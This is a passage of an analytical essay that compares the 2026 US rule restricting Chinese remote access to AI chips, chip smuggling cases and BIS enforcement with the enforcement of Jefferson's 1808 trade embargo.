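Chinese companies probably rent at least several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Prosecutors' figures in the Supermicro case imply that about 80,000 chips reached China, even assuming every server went there. Renting may therefore have supplied more computing power than any smuggling scheme that has come to court.

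### What the remote-access rule requires

The rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to ship a chip, or to transfer it later, if the chip will serve certain customers on a large scale. BIS thus kept part of its 2009 position and used its existing power over physical goods, rather than simply declaring that renting out a chip is an export.

Suppose a data-centre operator in Osaka orders 2,000 H100s from an American server builder and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. The server builder has to consider several points before shipping the chips.

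A licence may be necessary if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the customer itself is located elsewhere, so the Singapore subsidiary counts as a Chinese customer. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so the Osaka operator cannot avoid it by renting the chips to a Japanese reseller that passes access on to the subsidiary.

For the rule to apply, such customers must also get access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips. The Osaka rental exceeds this, at 15,832,000. Placing 500 of the chips in Tokyo would not bring the rental under the threshold if the sites were "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites connected so closely that they pool their machines, divide the work among themselves and keep copies of the same data, in effect operating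 as one.

The server builder must also have "knowledge" of the planned use at the time of the transaction. American export rules define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability of that use, and officials can infer this awareness if the seller deliberately avoided finding out. Because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires sellers to ask about ownership, a seller that asks nothing takes a considerable risk.

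If all these conditions hold, the server builder needs a licence, and BIS decides case by case. The treatment would be stricter if the Beijing company wanted to own the same chips in Osaka, because its application would then face a presumption of denial.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. Online retailers and social media companies run these systems on a very large scale. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security.

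The obligation continues after the sale. If the Osaka operator first rents its chips to a Japanese carmaker and later gives them to the Beijing company's subsidiary, the change of use can need a licence even if the chips never move. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, is responsible for complying, even if they had no part in the original export. The obligation also remains if the operator puts the chips into a Japanese-made server. For many goods, American rules ignore a small share of American content in a foreign product, but this rule applies however small that share is.

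Data centres that were already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". The wording is probably a response to the legal difficulty that, if the customer and the use stay the same, there may be no new export or transfer to punish. BIS can still refuse the operator its next order of chips.

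### The threshold in numbers of chips

For an H100, with a TPP of 15,832, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese customers without reaching the threshold. In practice it would rent out complete servers with eight chips each, so it could supply at most 94 servers.

The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Nvidia advertises 72 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for a machine with eight of them. As with the H100, this assumes sparsity, so the dense figure is half as large, or 4,500 trillion operations a second for each chip:

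TPP = 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

The limit is then 333 chips, or 41 complete servers. Because the rule counts computing power, it permits fewer chips as they improve, and BIS does not have to revise the rule for each generation.

A Chinese company could stay below the threshold and still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, at one foreign site without a licence. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s for this work. At the same efficiency, 757 H100s would finish in about 3,700 hours, or five months.

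A model that needed a hundred times as much computation would take more than 40 years to train on the same chips. The threshold therefore allows customers to train older or smaller models but not frontier models, at least at a single site. But it limits only the computing power available at one time. As developers find ways to train good models with less computation, a customer will be able to do more with the same 757 chips.

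The threshold could be read as applying to each customer separately or to several combined. The Bureau's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for service to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in one data centre, they exceed the limit only when counted together, so a cautious operator would add them up.

### Where the rule may leak

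A Chinese laboratory could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator would stay below the threshold and might not know about the other contracts. If the laboratory connected the sites itself, they would probably count as linked under the rule, but the operators would lack the knowledge that makes them responsible.

This would be a poor way to train a large model, because connections between cities are far slower than those inside a data centre. Engineers can let each site work alone for longer, but the cost and difficulty grow with the number of sites. To replace the 670,000 H100-equivalents in King's lower estimate, Chinese companies would need nearly 900 sites.

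Running a finished model is much easier to split across sites than training one, because each site can keep its own copy and answer different users with little need to communicate. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese laboratories may move training back to China and run their models overseas. The rule would then have made training harder but still allowed much of the running of finished models, provided the sites stayed small and separate.

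Hidden ownership is a more serious weakness. A Chinese company could have a local partner set up a firm in Dubai or Tokyo and rent a full cluster in that firm's name. The operator may ask for company records, but a parent that wants to stay hidden will not appear in them. Even the data centres' operators are often missing from public information. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 projects outside the United States, found no identified operator for 53 per cent of them. Many of those operators may have had nothing to hide, but an outsider who cannot identify a data centre's operator has little chance of finding out who owns the firms that rent its chips.

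The test also depends on headquarters, so a company that truly moves its management to Singapore may fall outside the test even if most of its engineers and investors are Chinese. BIS asks companies to examine ownership and control as well, but a 30 per cent Chinese stake does not by itself make the customer's ultimate parent Chinese.

The recommender exemption is hard to enforce for a company like ByteDance, which runs some of the world's largest video apps and also develops advanced language models. It could rent chips for recommendations under the exemption and use them at night to train a language model, which is not allowed. Newer recommender systems use some of the same methods as language models, so an operator that looks only at power use and network traffic may not be able to tell the two uses apart. The operator would need some right to audit the customer's work.

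BIS has little control over a data centre filled with Chinese chips. It has warned companies that using certain Huawei processors anywhere in the world may violate American rules, but a Malaysian operator that buys from Huawei does not depend on an American supplier for those machines. The problem is limited for now because Chinese factories struggle to make enough advanced chips for their own market.

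Data centres in the United States are a larger gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. An American seller that delivers chips to Texas has not exported them, just as a sale to Aivres is not an export. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that Chinese companies probably use chips in the United States, but that most prefer to use them in other countries because the American government can collect intelligence more easily at home. That preference could weaken if renting elsewhere becomes difficult.

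### Industry's objections and BIS's reasons

BIS presents the rule as a "logical extension" of the existing controls. It already required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, and it saw little sense in letting the same subsidiary rent them freely. In its view, large amounts of computing power could help train models that assist with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. It set the threshold to cover data centres that could train or run advanced models.

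The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), which represents American chip companies, complained that the government had developed the earlier AI Diffusion Rule "without formal industry consultation" and with inaccurate data, and that the rule could weaken American leadership. The new rule is narrower, because it does not set up a worldwide system of tiers, but companies again had to comply before they could respond formally.

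Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues in the comments. Operators that already had Chinese customers have a reasonable grievance, because they signed contracts while a published BIS opinion treated cloud computing as outside the regulations. Some now have 90 days to get a licence or give up the customer.

The commercial effects appeared within a week. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers were refusing to supply cloud companies that planned to rent any capacity to Chinese customers. Nvidia itself had limited such rentals to half of a customer's chips. The rule would allow 757 H100s, but a seller cannot easily monitor how many chips a data centre rents out after delivery, or to whom. A complete ban is simpler and makes it harder to accuse the seller of knowing about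 a violation.

Some operators then had more chips than customers. Thousands of B300s, another Blackwell chip, went up for resale, and rental prices for them had fallen about 7 per cent in a month. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The new licence requirement for five countries, which took effect on the same day, may have caused some of that.

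These losses do not necessarily mean the rule is badly designed. Any restriction on a large trade loses someone business, and other customers may take the chips at the lower price. A harder objection to answer is that the rule could reduce American influence over Chinese companies. A Chinese company that rents American chips depends on a provider that can watch its account and end its contract, whereas one that turns to Huawei or smugglers is much harder to observe. ChinaTalk argues for know-your-customer checks at cloud providers partly because the government does not know how much computing power China uses. BIS could have begun with compulsory reporting and restricted the rentals later, but reporting alone would have let the training continue, and BIS thinks the training itself is the danger.

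### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over remote access. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It does not explicitly address remote access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). A court might therefore decide that BIS had exceeded its power over goods by restricting it, especially if the chips had been in the same racks for years.

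The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access, so it could require licences and impose penalties for the access itself, without having to find a shipment or transfer. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Latham & Watkins (2026) describe it as covering remote access to items subject to the export regulations in the United States, so it could also close the gap for data centres there.

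Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the legislation on 30 July as still moving through Congress, and Nanos and colleagues listed it on 4 December among the measures still to come, so it is not yet law. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

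The wording of the Remote Access Security Act could create new loopholes. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports the bill but calls the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure services too narrow. If the law named only some types of service, a provider could offer much the same computing power through another type, just as Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the export limits.

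### American ships that stayed abroad

The nearest parallel in 1808 is the American merchant ship that was already in a foreign port when the embargo began. The first act barred ships from leaving American ports, but Congress did not order those abroad to come home. A captain who heard the news in Lisbon or Calcutta could return and leave his ship idle at the wharf, or stay out and earn high freight rates carrying cargo between foreign ports.

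It is hard to say how many American ships traded between foreign ports, because American customs collectors recorded only ships that entered or left their own ports. But there were enough American ships in Europe for Napoleon to act against them. His Bayonne Decree of 17 April 1808 ordered the seizure of American ships in ports under French control. He argued that the embargo forbade such ships to be at sea, so they must really be British or sailing with false papers. This let him claim that the seizures helped Jefferson enforce American law.

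A ship that stayed abroad during the embargo and the chips in a Malaysian data centre are both valuable assets, made or owned by people the government can regulate, that have moved beyond the border where officials normally check them. Their owners can sell transport or computation without moving the assets permanently to the customer's country or bringing them back to the United States. A rule that applies only when an asset leaves the country can't restrict those later sales.

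However, American ships that carried foreign cargo between foreign ports undermined the embargo less than rented chips undermine the chip controls. A rented H100 supplies the computing power that the controls are meant to withhold. Jefferson mainly wanted to deprive Britain of American goods and trade, and these ships did not supply American flour or cotton. They did offer Britain useful shipping, and they exposed American sailors to the seizures that the embargo was supposed to prevent.

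Cloud providers also have much more control over their rented chips than shipowners had over ships abroad. A Boston owner who wanted to recall a ship had to send a letter, which could take more than a month to reach a European port, and the captain might already have sailed. A cloud provider can close a customer's account in minutes. It may not want to lose the income, but BIS can threaten to stop its future supply of chips. Congress had weaker leverage of this kind, since owners would eventually want their ships to come home, but the embargo acts set no penalty for having stayed away.

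Cutting off a customer stops only future work. A laboratory that has already downloaded its model's weights can copy them and run the model elsewhere, so the provider has to act before training ends.

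## Profit, penalties and enforcement

Most people who carried flour to Jamaica or sent servers to China did it for money. How many shipments officials have to catch before the business stops paying depends on five quantities:

- c: what the goods cost at home
- s: what they sell for at the other end
- t: the cost of moving them, including brokers, bribes and false papers
- q: the chance that officials catch the shipment
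- F: any penalty on top of losing the goods

The smuggler pays c and t in every case. If the shipment gets through, it brings in s. If officials catch it, the smuggler gets nothing and pays F. On average, a shipment makes money when

(1 − q)s − c − t − qF > 0

The break-even chance of being caught is therefore

q* = (s − c − t) ÷ (s + F)

Suppose goods that cost 1 at home sell for 1.5 and cost 0.1 to move. If a smuggler who is caught loses only the goods, q* is 0.4 ÷ 1.5, or about 27 per cent, so officials have to catch more than one shipment in four to make the trade unprofitable. If he must also pay a fine of 1, q* falls to 0.4 ÷ 2.5, or 16 per cent, and catching one in six is enough. Fines are a cheap substitute for patrols as long as the courts impose them and smugglers can pay.

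### Flour, timber and the bond

Flour cost $6.50 a barrel at Eastport in 1808 and sold for $12.50 on Indian Island, a short boat trip away. If a boatman charged $1 a barrel, which is a guess, the profit was $5 a barrel and q* was 5 ÷ 12.50, or 40 per cent. To remove the expected profit, customs officers would have had to stop two boats in every five, often at night or in fog.

Smugglers could accept an even higher chance of failure when their goods had no other buyer. Van Dusen's raft on Lake Champlain was worth $25,000, and woodsmen had already cut much of the lake's timber when Congress banned exports by land. The money to produce it had been spent, and the only new expense was the $800 for the crew, so recovering the raft made financial sense unless the chance of failure was above 97 per cent. An export ban is probably hardest to enforce in its first season, while people still hold stocks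 they produced for the foreign market.

On a voyage from an American port to Jamaica, the shipowner also risked the bond. Suppose a ship worth $5,000 carried 1,000 barrels of flour bought at $6.50 each. The ship and cargo were worth $11,500, and the bond was double that, or $23,000. The flour sold for $25 a barrel in Jamaica. After paying for the flour and spending $3,000 to run the ship, the owner made $15,500.

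The formula changes slightly here because the captain had sold the flour before the government could sue. An owner who lost the case paid the bond but kept the money from the sale, so the break-even chance of losing was 15,500 ÷ 23,000, or 67 per cent. An owner who was certain to lose had no financial reason to make the voyage, but one who saw a better than one-in-three chance of convincing a court that a storm had driven the ship south could expect to profit. The sixfold bond of January 1809 lowered the break-even chance to 22 per cent.

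*Reluctant Nationalists* (Mashaw 2007), a history of early federal administration, lists other penalties. Anyone knowingly involved in a forbidden voyage faced a fine of $1,000 to $20,000, and the ship and cargo could be forfeited. Customs officers would no longer accept the master's oath, which in effect ended his career. But an owner could avoid much of this by keeping the ship abroad. Many of the 594 ships that left with permits to fetch property did not return. A historian whom Mashaw quotes describes their owners as "gladly forfeiting bond for the freedom and profits of the neutral trade".

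Gallatin reduced the temptation without raising the bond. In May 1808 he told collectors that a moderate shipment of provisions was not suspicious in itself if it was worth no more than one-eighth of the bond. In the example above, that allowed $2,875 worth of flour, or about 440 barrels. Smuggling them to Jamaica would have brought in about $5,200 after expenses, which lowers the break-even chance from 67 per cent to about 23 per cent. Tripling the bond would have had the same effect, but under this rule an honest owner paid nothing extra and lost only the right to fill the ship with flour. In a letter printed in *The Writings of Albert Gallatin, vol. 1*, Gallatin told Jefferson that there could now be "no temptation to carry away the article".

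### Chip prices and today's penalties

Epoch AI estimates that servers resell in China for one and a half to two times what the server builder charged, and the formula can use that ratio directly. Air freight adds very little to the cost of a server, so most of t would go to brokers, front companies and repackaging. The table uses an assumed value of 0.1 for t. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction.

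| Resale price | Loss of the goods only | Fine equal to the purchase price | Fine of twice the purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the purchase price | 27% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 times the purchase price | 45% | 30% | 23% |

The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to fines of more than $200 million. One was a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s.

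A fine deters only people who expect to pay it. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes the US attorney in Houston as saying that Hao Global, which smuggled H100s and H200s, "had virtually no assets or resources". For a company like that, the first column of the table is the realistic one, however large the nominal fine.

Keeping a company poor gives less protection against prison than against fines. Dennis gives the maximum sentence as 20 years and counts eleven people charged since November 2025. The risk also grows with each shipment, so someone with a 16 per cent chance of being caught each time has an 83 per cent chance of being caught at least once in ten shipments. Profit on other shipments can make up for lost ones but not for a prison sentence, so a cautious person may stop well before the break-even point. Brokers who stay in China, however, have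 little reason to fear an American prison.

Catching more shipments also makes the remaining ones more valuable, so a government that increases its patrols should not expect smugglers' profits to stay the same. If scarcity pushed the resale price up to three times the purchase price, smugglers who faced no fine would break even at a 63 per cent chance of being caught. To make smuggling unprofitable, officials would have to catch more than twice as many shipments as they would if the resale price were 1.5 times the purchase price. Seizures would still be useful, because fewer Chinese buyers can pay the higher price.

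### Collectors and their neighbours

In 1808 the chance of being caught depended mostly on the customs service. Seo puts its staff at just over a thousand for the entire Atlantic coast. Collectors lived among the merchants whose ships they inspected. The government paid collectors wholly or partly in fees and commissions, so they relied on those merchants for a living and lost much of their income when trade stopped.

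A collector could make money from a seizure, since the law gave revenue officers up to half the value of forfeited ships and cargoes. But if a court ruled that he had acted wrongly, he had to pay the damages himself. If the damages equalled the value of the goods and his share was half, he had to win at least two cases in three to avoid losing money. David Gelston, the collector of New York, received $37,000 from seizures during 18 years in office but lost $107,000 in a single lawsuit.

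Congress nevertheless asked collectors to take more risks in the act of 25 April 1808. They could detain any ship with cargo for another American port if "in their opinions" its owner intended to evade the embargo, and the ship had to wait until the President decided the case. An opinion was a lower standard than the "reason to suspect" that naval officers needed to stop a ship.

Gallatin tried to make these opinions consistent. Three days after the act, he sent collectors a list of grounds for suspicion, which included unusual quantities or prices, goods that the West Indies consumed, earlier evasions by the same people and business ties with agents of foreign nations. In eleven months he sent 584 circulars and letters about the embargo. Jefferson had left these decisions to him and told him to count the President as a vote for detention when in doubt.

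The list covered much honest trade. North Carolina shipped mainly provisions, lumber and naval stores, all of which counted as suspicious, so a strict collector there held up much of the state's commerce. Gallatin admitted that the rules were more oppressive there than elsewhere, but wrote, "Yet how to discriminate I do not know."

Seizures were also hard to time. Officers stopped the sloop *Active* after it left the wharf without a permit, but the Supreme Court later ruled that it had not broken the law because it was still inside the port. If a collector waited until the offence was complete, the ship might escape.

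### The Charleston rice ship

The embargo's first serious legal defeat came in Charleston. The collector there refused to clear a ship carrying rice to Baltimore. He said publicly that he did not find the ship suspicious, but that the President's instructions required him to detain ships with such cargoes. The owner went to court. In *Ex parte Gilchrist*, Justice William Johnson ordered the collector to let the ship go, because the act called for the collector's own opinion, not the President's.

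Jefferson, who had appointed Johnson to the Supreme Court, was furious. He got a contrary opinion from his Attorney General, Caesar Rodney, had it published, and told the collectors to follow it instead of the ruling.

The President could instruct a collector to detain a ship, but he could not stop the owner from suing the collector for damages, usually before a state jury. Collectors with property to lose were the most careful, and Gallatin warned Jefferson that most collectors would not "risk all they are worth in doubtful cases".

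In 1815, six years after the embargo ended, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion protected a collector even if he had formed it hastily. William Otis, a collector in Massachusetts, had to appeal to the Court three times to escape liability in one case, which ended in 1826.

### Gallatin's letter of July 1808

By the summer, Gallatin thought he had nearly stopped evasion under cover of the coasting trade, apart from the flour that Governor Sullivan's certificates let through. But smugglers were now leaving port without papers and selling their cargoes to British ships at sea, or sailing on to Nova Scotia or the West Indies. They never asked for clearance and so never gave a bond, which made the rules that had worked on the coasting trade useless against them.

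On 29 July Gallatin wrote to Jefferson from New York that the embargo could continue only if Congress barred ships from moving without the government's special permission and let collectors seize property anywhere and remove the rudders of ships in harbour, without being liable to lawsuits. He also wanted "a little army" along the Canadian border. He called these arbitrary powers "equally dangerous and odious", but argued that a measure as drastic as the embargo needed equally drastic enforcement. If Congress would not grant the powers, he thought it should give up the embargo, and in that case he saw no alternative but war unless the European powers changed their policies.

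The historian Bradford Perkins suspected that Gallatin hoped to shock the President into reconsidering. If so, he failed. Jefferson answered on 11 August that Congress "must legalize all means which may be necessary to obtain it's end" (quoted in the blog post *Congress must legalize all means ... necessary to obtain it's ends*, elektratig, 2009).

### Troops, gunboats and lost goodwill

Jefferson had already turned to force on Lake Champlain. On 19 April he proclaimed that people there were forming "insurrections", a step the law required before he could call out troops. According to Seo, this backfired. The residents of St Albans, Vermont, who saw themselves as feeding their families, replied that they were true and faithful citizens. Some militiamen refused to fire on smugglers or released their prisoners, and others joined the smugglers when their three months of service ended. By October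 the state's governor relied on regular troops.

The navy sent the warships *Wasp* and *Argus* to the Massachusetts coast. The *Chesapeake*, the frigate the British had fired on in 1807, was stopping American merchant ships off Block Island and had sent eight into port by mid-August. Gallatin wanted gunboats for the smaller harbours but could get only four. He heard that an armed crowd had stood on the wharf at Newburyport and kept customs officers away while a ship sailed. Resistance at Oswego, on Lake Ontario, grew until New York's governor agreed to send militia.

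On 6 August Gallatin told Jefferson that their party had an almost even chance of losing the presidential election that autumn if the embargo was still in force on 1 October. Their candidate, James Madison, won, but the Federalists, who opposed the embargo, gained ground in New England's legislatures.

The government also began to treat whole communities as suspects. In November Jefferson proposed that nobody from a town "tainted with a general spirit of disobedience" should get a permit unless he could prove he had never supported resistance. An honest merchant in such a town would have had less reason to obey, because he could be refused a permit because of his neighbours' conduct.

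### Juries that would not convict

In September 1808 Judge John Davis of Massachusetts, though a Federalist, upheld the embargo in *United States v. The William*. He ruled that Congress could impose it under its power to regulate commerce and as a preparation for war. According to *United States v. The William and The Phenomena of Jury Nullification* (Lederman, 2016), Davis also rejected jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone because they object to the law. Samuel Dexter, the lawyer who had lost the argument, kept telling juries that the embargo was unconstitutional, even after Davis threatened to hold him in contempt.

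Davis could not control the jurors. When officers seized a ship on the water, a judge usually heard the case alone, and Davis condemned most of the ships in these cases. Juries heard suits over bonds and fines. For 1808 and 1809, Mashaw reports 12 convictions and 53 acquittals by federal juries in Massachusetts. John Quincy Adams, recently a senator for the state, wrote late in 1808 that the court had tried more than forty cases without a conviction by jury.

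Juries convicted in 12 of 65 cases, or 18 per cent. The Jamaica voyage broke even at a 67 per cent chance of being penalised under the original bond and a 22 per cent chance under the sixfold one. Even if the government had discovered and prosecuted every offence, an 18 per cent conviction rate would have left the voyage profitable on average under the sixfold bond. Some of the 53 acquitted defendants were presumably innocent, and juries did not have to explain their verdicts. Still, Congress was unlikely to pass an increase in the bond large enough to make up for jurors who refused to enforce it.

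In Vermont, prosecutors overreached by charging Frederick Hoxie with treason, and the charge failed because he had acted for private gain. No general federal law prohibited conspiracy, and Congress had recently debated and declined to pass one against treasonable conspiracies. Jefferson had expected capital convictions, and in September he asked to decide personally which offenders should face death and which long imprisonment.

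Prosecutors can now charge the people who planned a shipment together without having to call it treason. In the 1860s Congress made it a crime to conspire to break any federal law, and the charges in the Supermicro and Earthmade cases both include conspiracy.

### The Enforcement Act of January 1809

In the Enforcement Act of 9 January 1809, Congress gave Jefferson most of what Gallatin had asked for. The act did much more than raise the bond.

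- Nobody could load a ship without a collector's permit. The collector could refuse one on his own opinion or on the President's instructions, which removed the objection in *Gilchrist*.
- Collectors could seize goods on land that were "apparently on their way" to foreign territory.
- A captain who claimed that bad weather or capture had forced him into a foreign port needed the testimony of every living member of the crew.
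- Informers received half of any fine that resulted from their information.
- The President could use the army, navy and militia to prevent violations as well as to put down riots.

Congress was less willing to protect the collectors. Gallatin had wanted federal courts to hear all suits against them, and a Treasury certificate that a seizure was reasonable to protect them from damages. Instead, Congress let collectors cite the President's instructions in their defence, and made anyone who sued a collector and lost pay three times his costs. State juries still made the final decision on most claims for damages. Even members who were ready to send troops to the wharves would not take these cases away from juries, which Americans had valued as protection against officials since colonial times.

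The Enforcement Act provoked the strongest resistance so far. The governor of Connecticut refused to choose militia officers to help with enforcement, and the legislature forbade state officials to assist. In Massachusetts, Levi Lincoln, who had succeeded Sullivan, did choose officers. The legislature censured him, and he told Jefferson that he feared impeachment. Fifty-one days after the act, Jefferson signed the law that ended the embargo.

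In Mashaw's view, the Treasury built a system that could restrain American trade, so the embargo was not an administrative failure. But he thinks the powers it needed were politically intolerable, and the sequence of events supports him on that point. Each new power affected people who had broken no law, such as a farmer with a loaded cart near the border, and many of them sat on juries, served in the militia or voted for governors.

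### BIS and the trade it watches

BIS has little of the physical presence that the customs collectors had. CNAS put BIS's whole budget at $191 million in mid-2025, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. That money also has to cover many goods besides chips. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 45 times the enforcement budget. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases.

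The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think even this would not fully close the gap, partly because the agency's technology is out of date. They favour methods that do not need many more government staff.

Rewarding informers is one of the cheaper ways to improve enforcement. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, following a Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays between 10 and 30 per cent. The Enforcement Act similarly gave informers a half share, but an informer in 1809 might have to go on living in a small port among the people he had reported. An accountant at a server company risks a career, for which 10 per cent of a $200 million penalty would be ample compensation. The incentive is weakest where the offender is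 a shell company with no money to pay the penalty.

### What a seller has to know

For now, BIS depends heavily on sellers to judge their customers. Once a distributor or reseller has bought chips, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens next unless they had "knowledge" that the buyer intended to divert the chips. As in the remote-access rule, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the buyer intended to do so.

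BIS publishes a list of red flags, warning signs that oblige a seller to ask questions. Examples include a buyer who is reluctant to explain what the goods are for, has little business background or names a freight company as the final destination. Avellar and Grunewald note that a seller must not "self-blind" by avoiding information that would reveal a problem. A red flag does not prohibit a sale if the seller gets a satisfactory answer.

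The list resembles Gallatin's grounds for suspicion, but the people who apply it have different incentives. A collector who detained an honest ship could lose his savings. A seller who turns away a buyer loses a sale, whether the buyer is honest or a smuggler. Being careful only reduces the seller's chance of being prosecuted later, and this benefit is smaller if another company resold the servers in between.

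McGuire writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after it changed owners, when it had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, yet went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Together, and so soon after BIS had tightened the rules on Chinese ownership, these facts were a good reason to find out who controlled the company and who was paying, even though a legitimate young cloud company may also have few customers and borrow heavily to buy hardware.

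Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to get chips from other Nvidia customers. BIS could make refusals to sell more effective by requiring sellers to report them, though a false suspicion would then cut an honest buyer off from the whole market.

### The replica servers

A seller can ask to see the machines, but the Supermicro indictment suggests how a determined buyer might deceive it. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants allegedly put non-working replica servers in a facility to replace those they had already sent to China, and added manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to the replicas. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

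An inspector who only counted boxes and copied down serial numbers would have found nothing wrong. Switching the machines on would have exposed the replicas, and calling the law firm might have too. Treasury officials faced a simpler version of this trick in late 1808, when they learned that many ships were loading a third more flour than their certificates allowed and selling the surplus to foreign ships off the coast. Gallatin ordered collectors to spot-check ships that were loaded and already had permission to leave.

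The case also exposes a weakness in leaving enforcement to companies. One of the accused co-founded Supermicro, so the compliance staff may have worked for someone with a motive to deceive them. If the charges are true, better questions to the buyer would not have been enough without compliance staff whom the company's own executives could not mislead or overrule.

### The hearings of December 2026

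Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive in late November 2026 after a brief absence. On 1 December members of the House of Representatives questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he told a Senate committee. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

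His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was more precise. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planning to, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He said Nvidia would cooperate with any government inquiry and had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. He also argued that no company could stop smuggling alone.

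Even if all of this is accurate, it does not settle whether Nvidia met the legal standard. A seller who does not believe that a customer is diverting chips may still be aware of a high probability that it is, or have ignored red flags that should have been investigated. Huang said he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025, although the *New York Times* and *The Information* had reported it in detail in August 2024. In Nvidia's favour, general news about smuggling does not give a seller knowledge about a particular buyer, and the law treats each transaction separately. Investigators would need Nvidia's files on Megaspeed to find out what questions Nvidia's staff asked and what answers they received.

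The senators did not learn how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire considers this the most important question of the week and calls Huang's answers evasive. Huang told the senators that he could not be held accountable for the companies his customers sold to. That is close to the legal position after a resale, if Nvidia did not know what the reseller planned.

Senators of both parties were critical, but not all blamed the same people. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying about sales to China and asked why the government had let him put national security at risk. The committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick,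 the Secretary of Commerce, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). BIS is part of his department, so his testimony could help establish what the government knew about Megaspeed and when.

### Who pays and who resists

People resist a control partly according to what it costs them, and their means of resisting depend on their position.

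| Control | Who bears much of the cost | How they can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and detentions, 1808 | Shipowners, sailors and farmers | Lawsuits, false papers, acquittals and mobs |
| Personal liability for seizures, 1808 | Collectors | Letting doubtful ships go |
| Licences to sell chips to China | Nvidia and other American sellers | Lobbying and redesigned chips |
| Licences for the five countries | Buyers there without an American parent company | Appeals to their own governments, or other suppliers |
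| Remote-access rule | Data-centre operators and their Chinese customers | Comments to BIS and hidden ownership |
| Checks on customers | Sellers, and small buyers who must prove who they are | Asking as little as the law allows |

The embargo hurt the people whose help the government needed to enforce it. A Massachusetts juror might be a sailor without a ship or a shopkeeper whose customers had no wages. The fall in trade also reduced customs duties, the government's main source of revenue, while Jefferson was asking for more patrols and troops. Callaway attributes the end of the embargo to this loss of revenue and to growing opposition at home.

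Few American jurors lose anything when BIS refuses a licence for an H200, so prosecutors have much less reason than under the embargo to fear that a jury will side with the smuggler. BIS is also not funded by the trade it restricts. CNAS expects fines to largely cover additional spending on enforcement, although that depends on catching companies with the assets to pay them.

Resistance to the chip controls is more likely to come from sellers and from abroad. Nvidia loses revenue when it refuses a large customer, and it can afford to lobby Washington, as a Vermont farmer in 1808 could not. Malaysian data-centre companies have no vote in American elections, but their government controls the ports and warehouses where American investigators need help. BIS can punish both groups, but it also relies on them for information, and a company or customs office that feels badly treated can volunteer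 nothing beyond what the rules require.

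## How much got through, and whether evasion caused the embargo's failure

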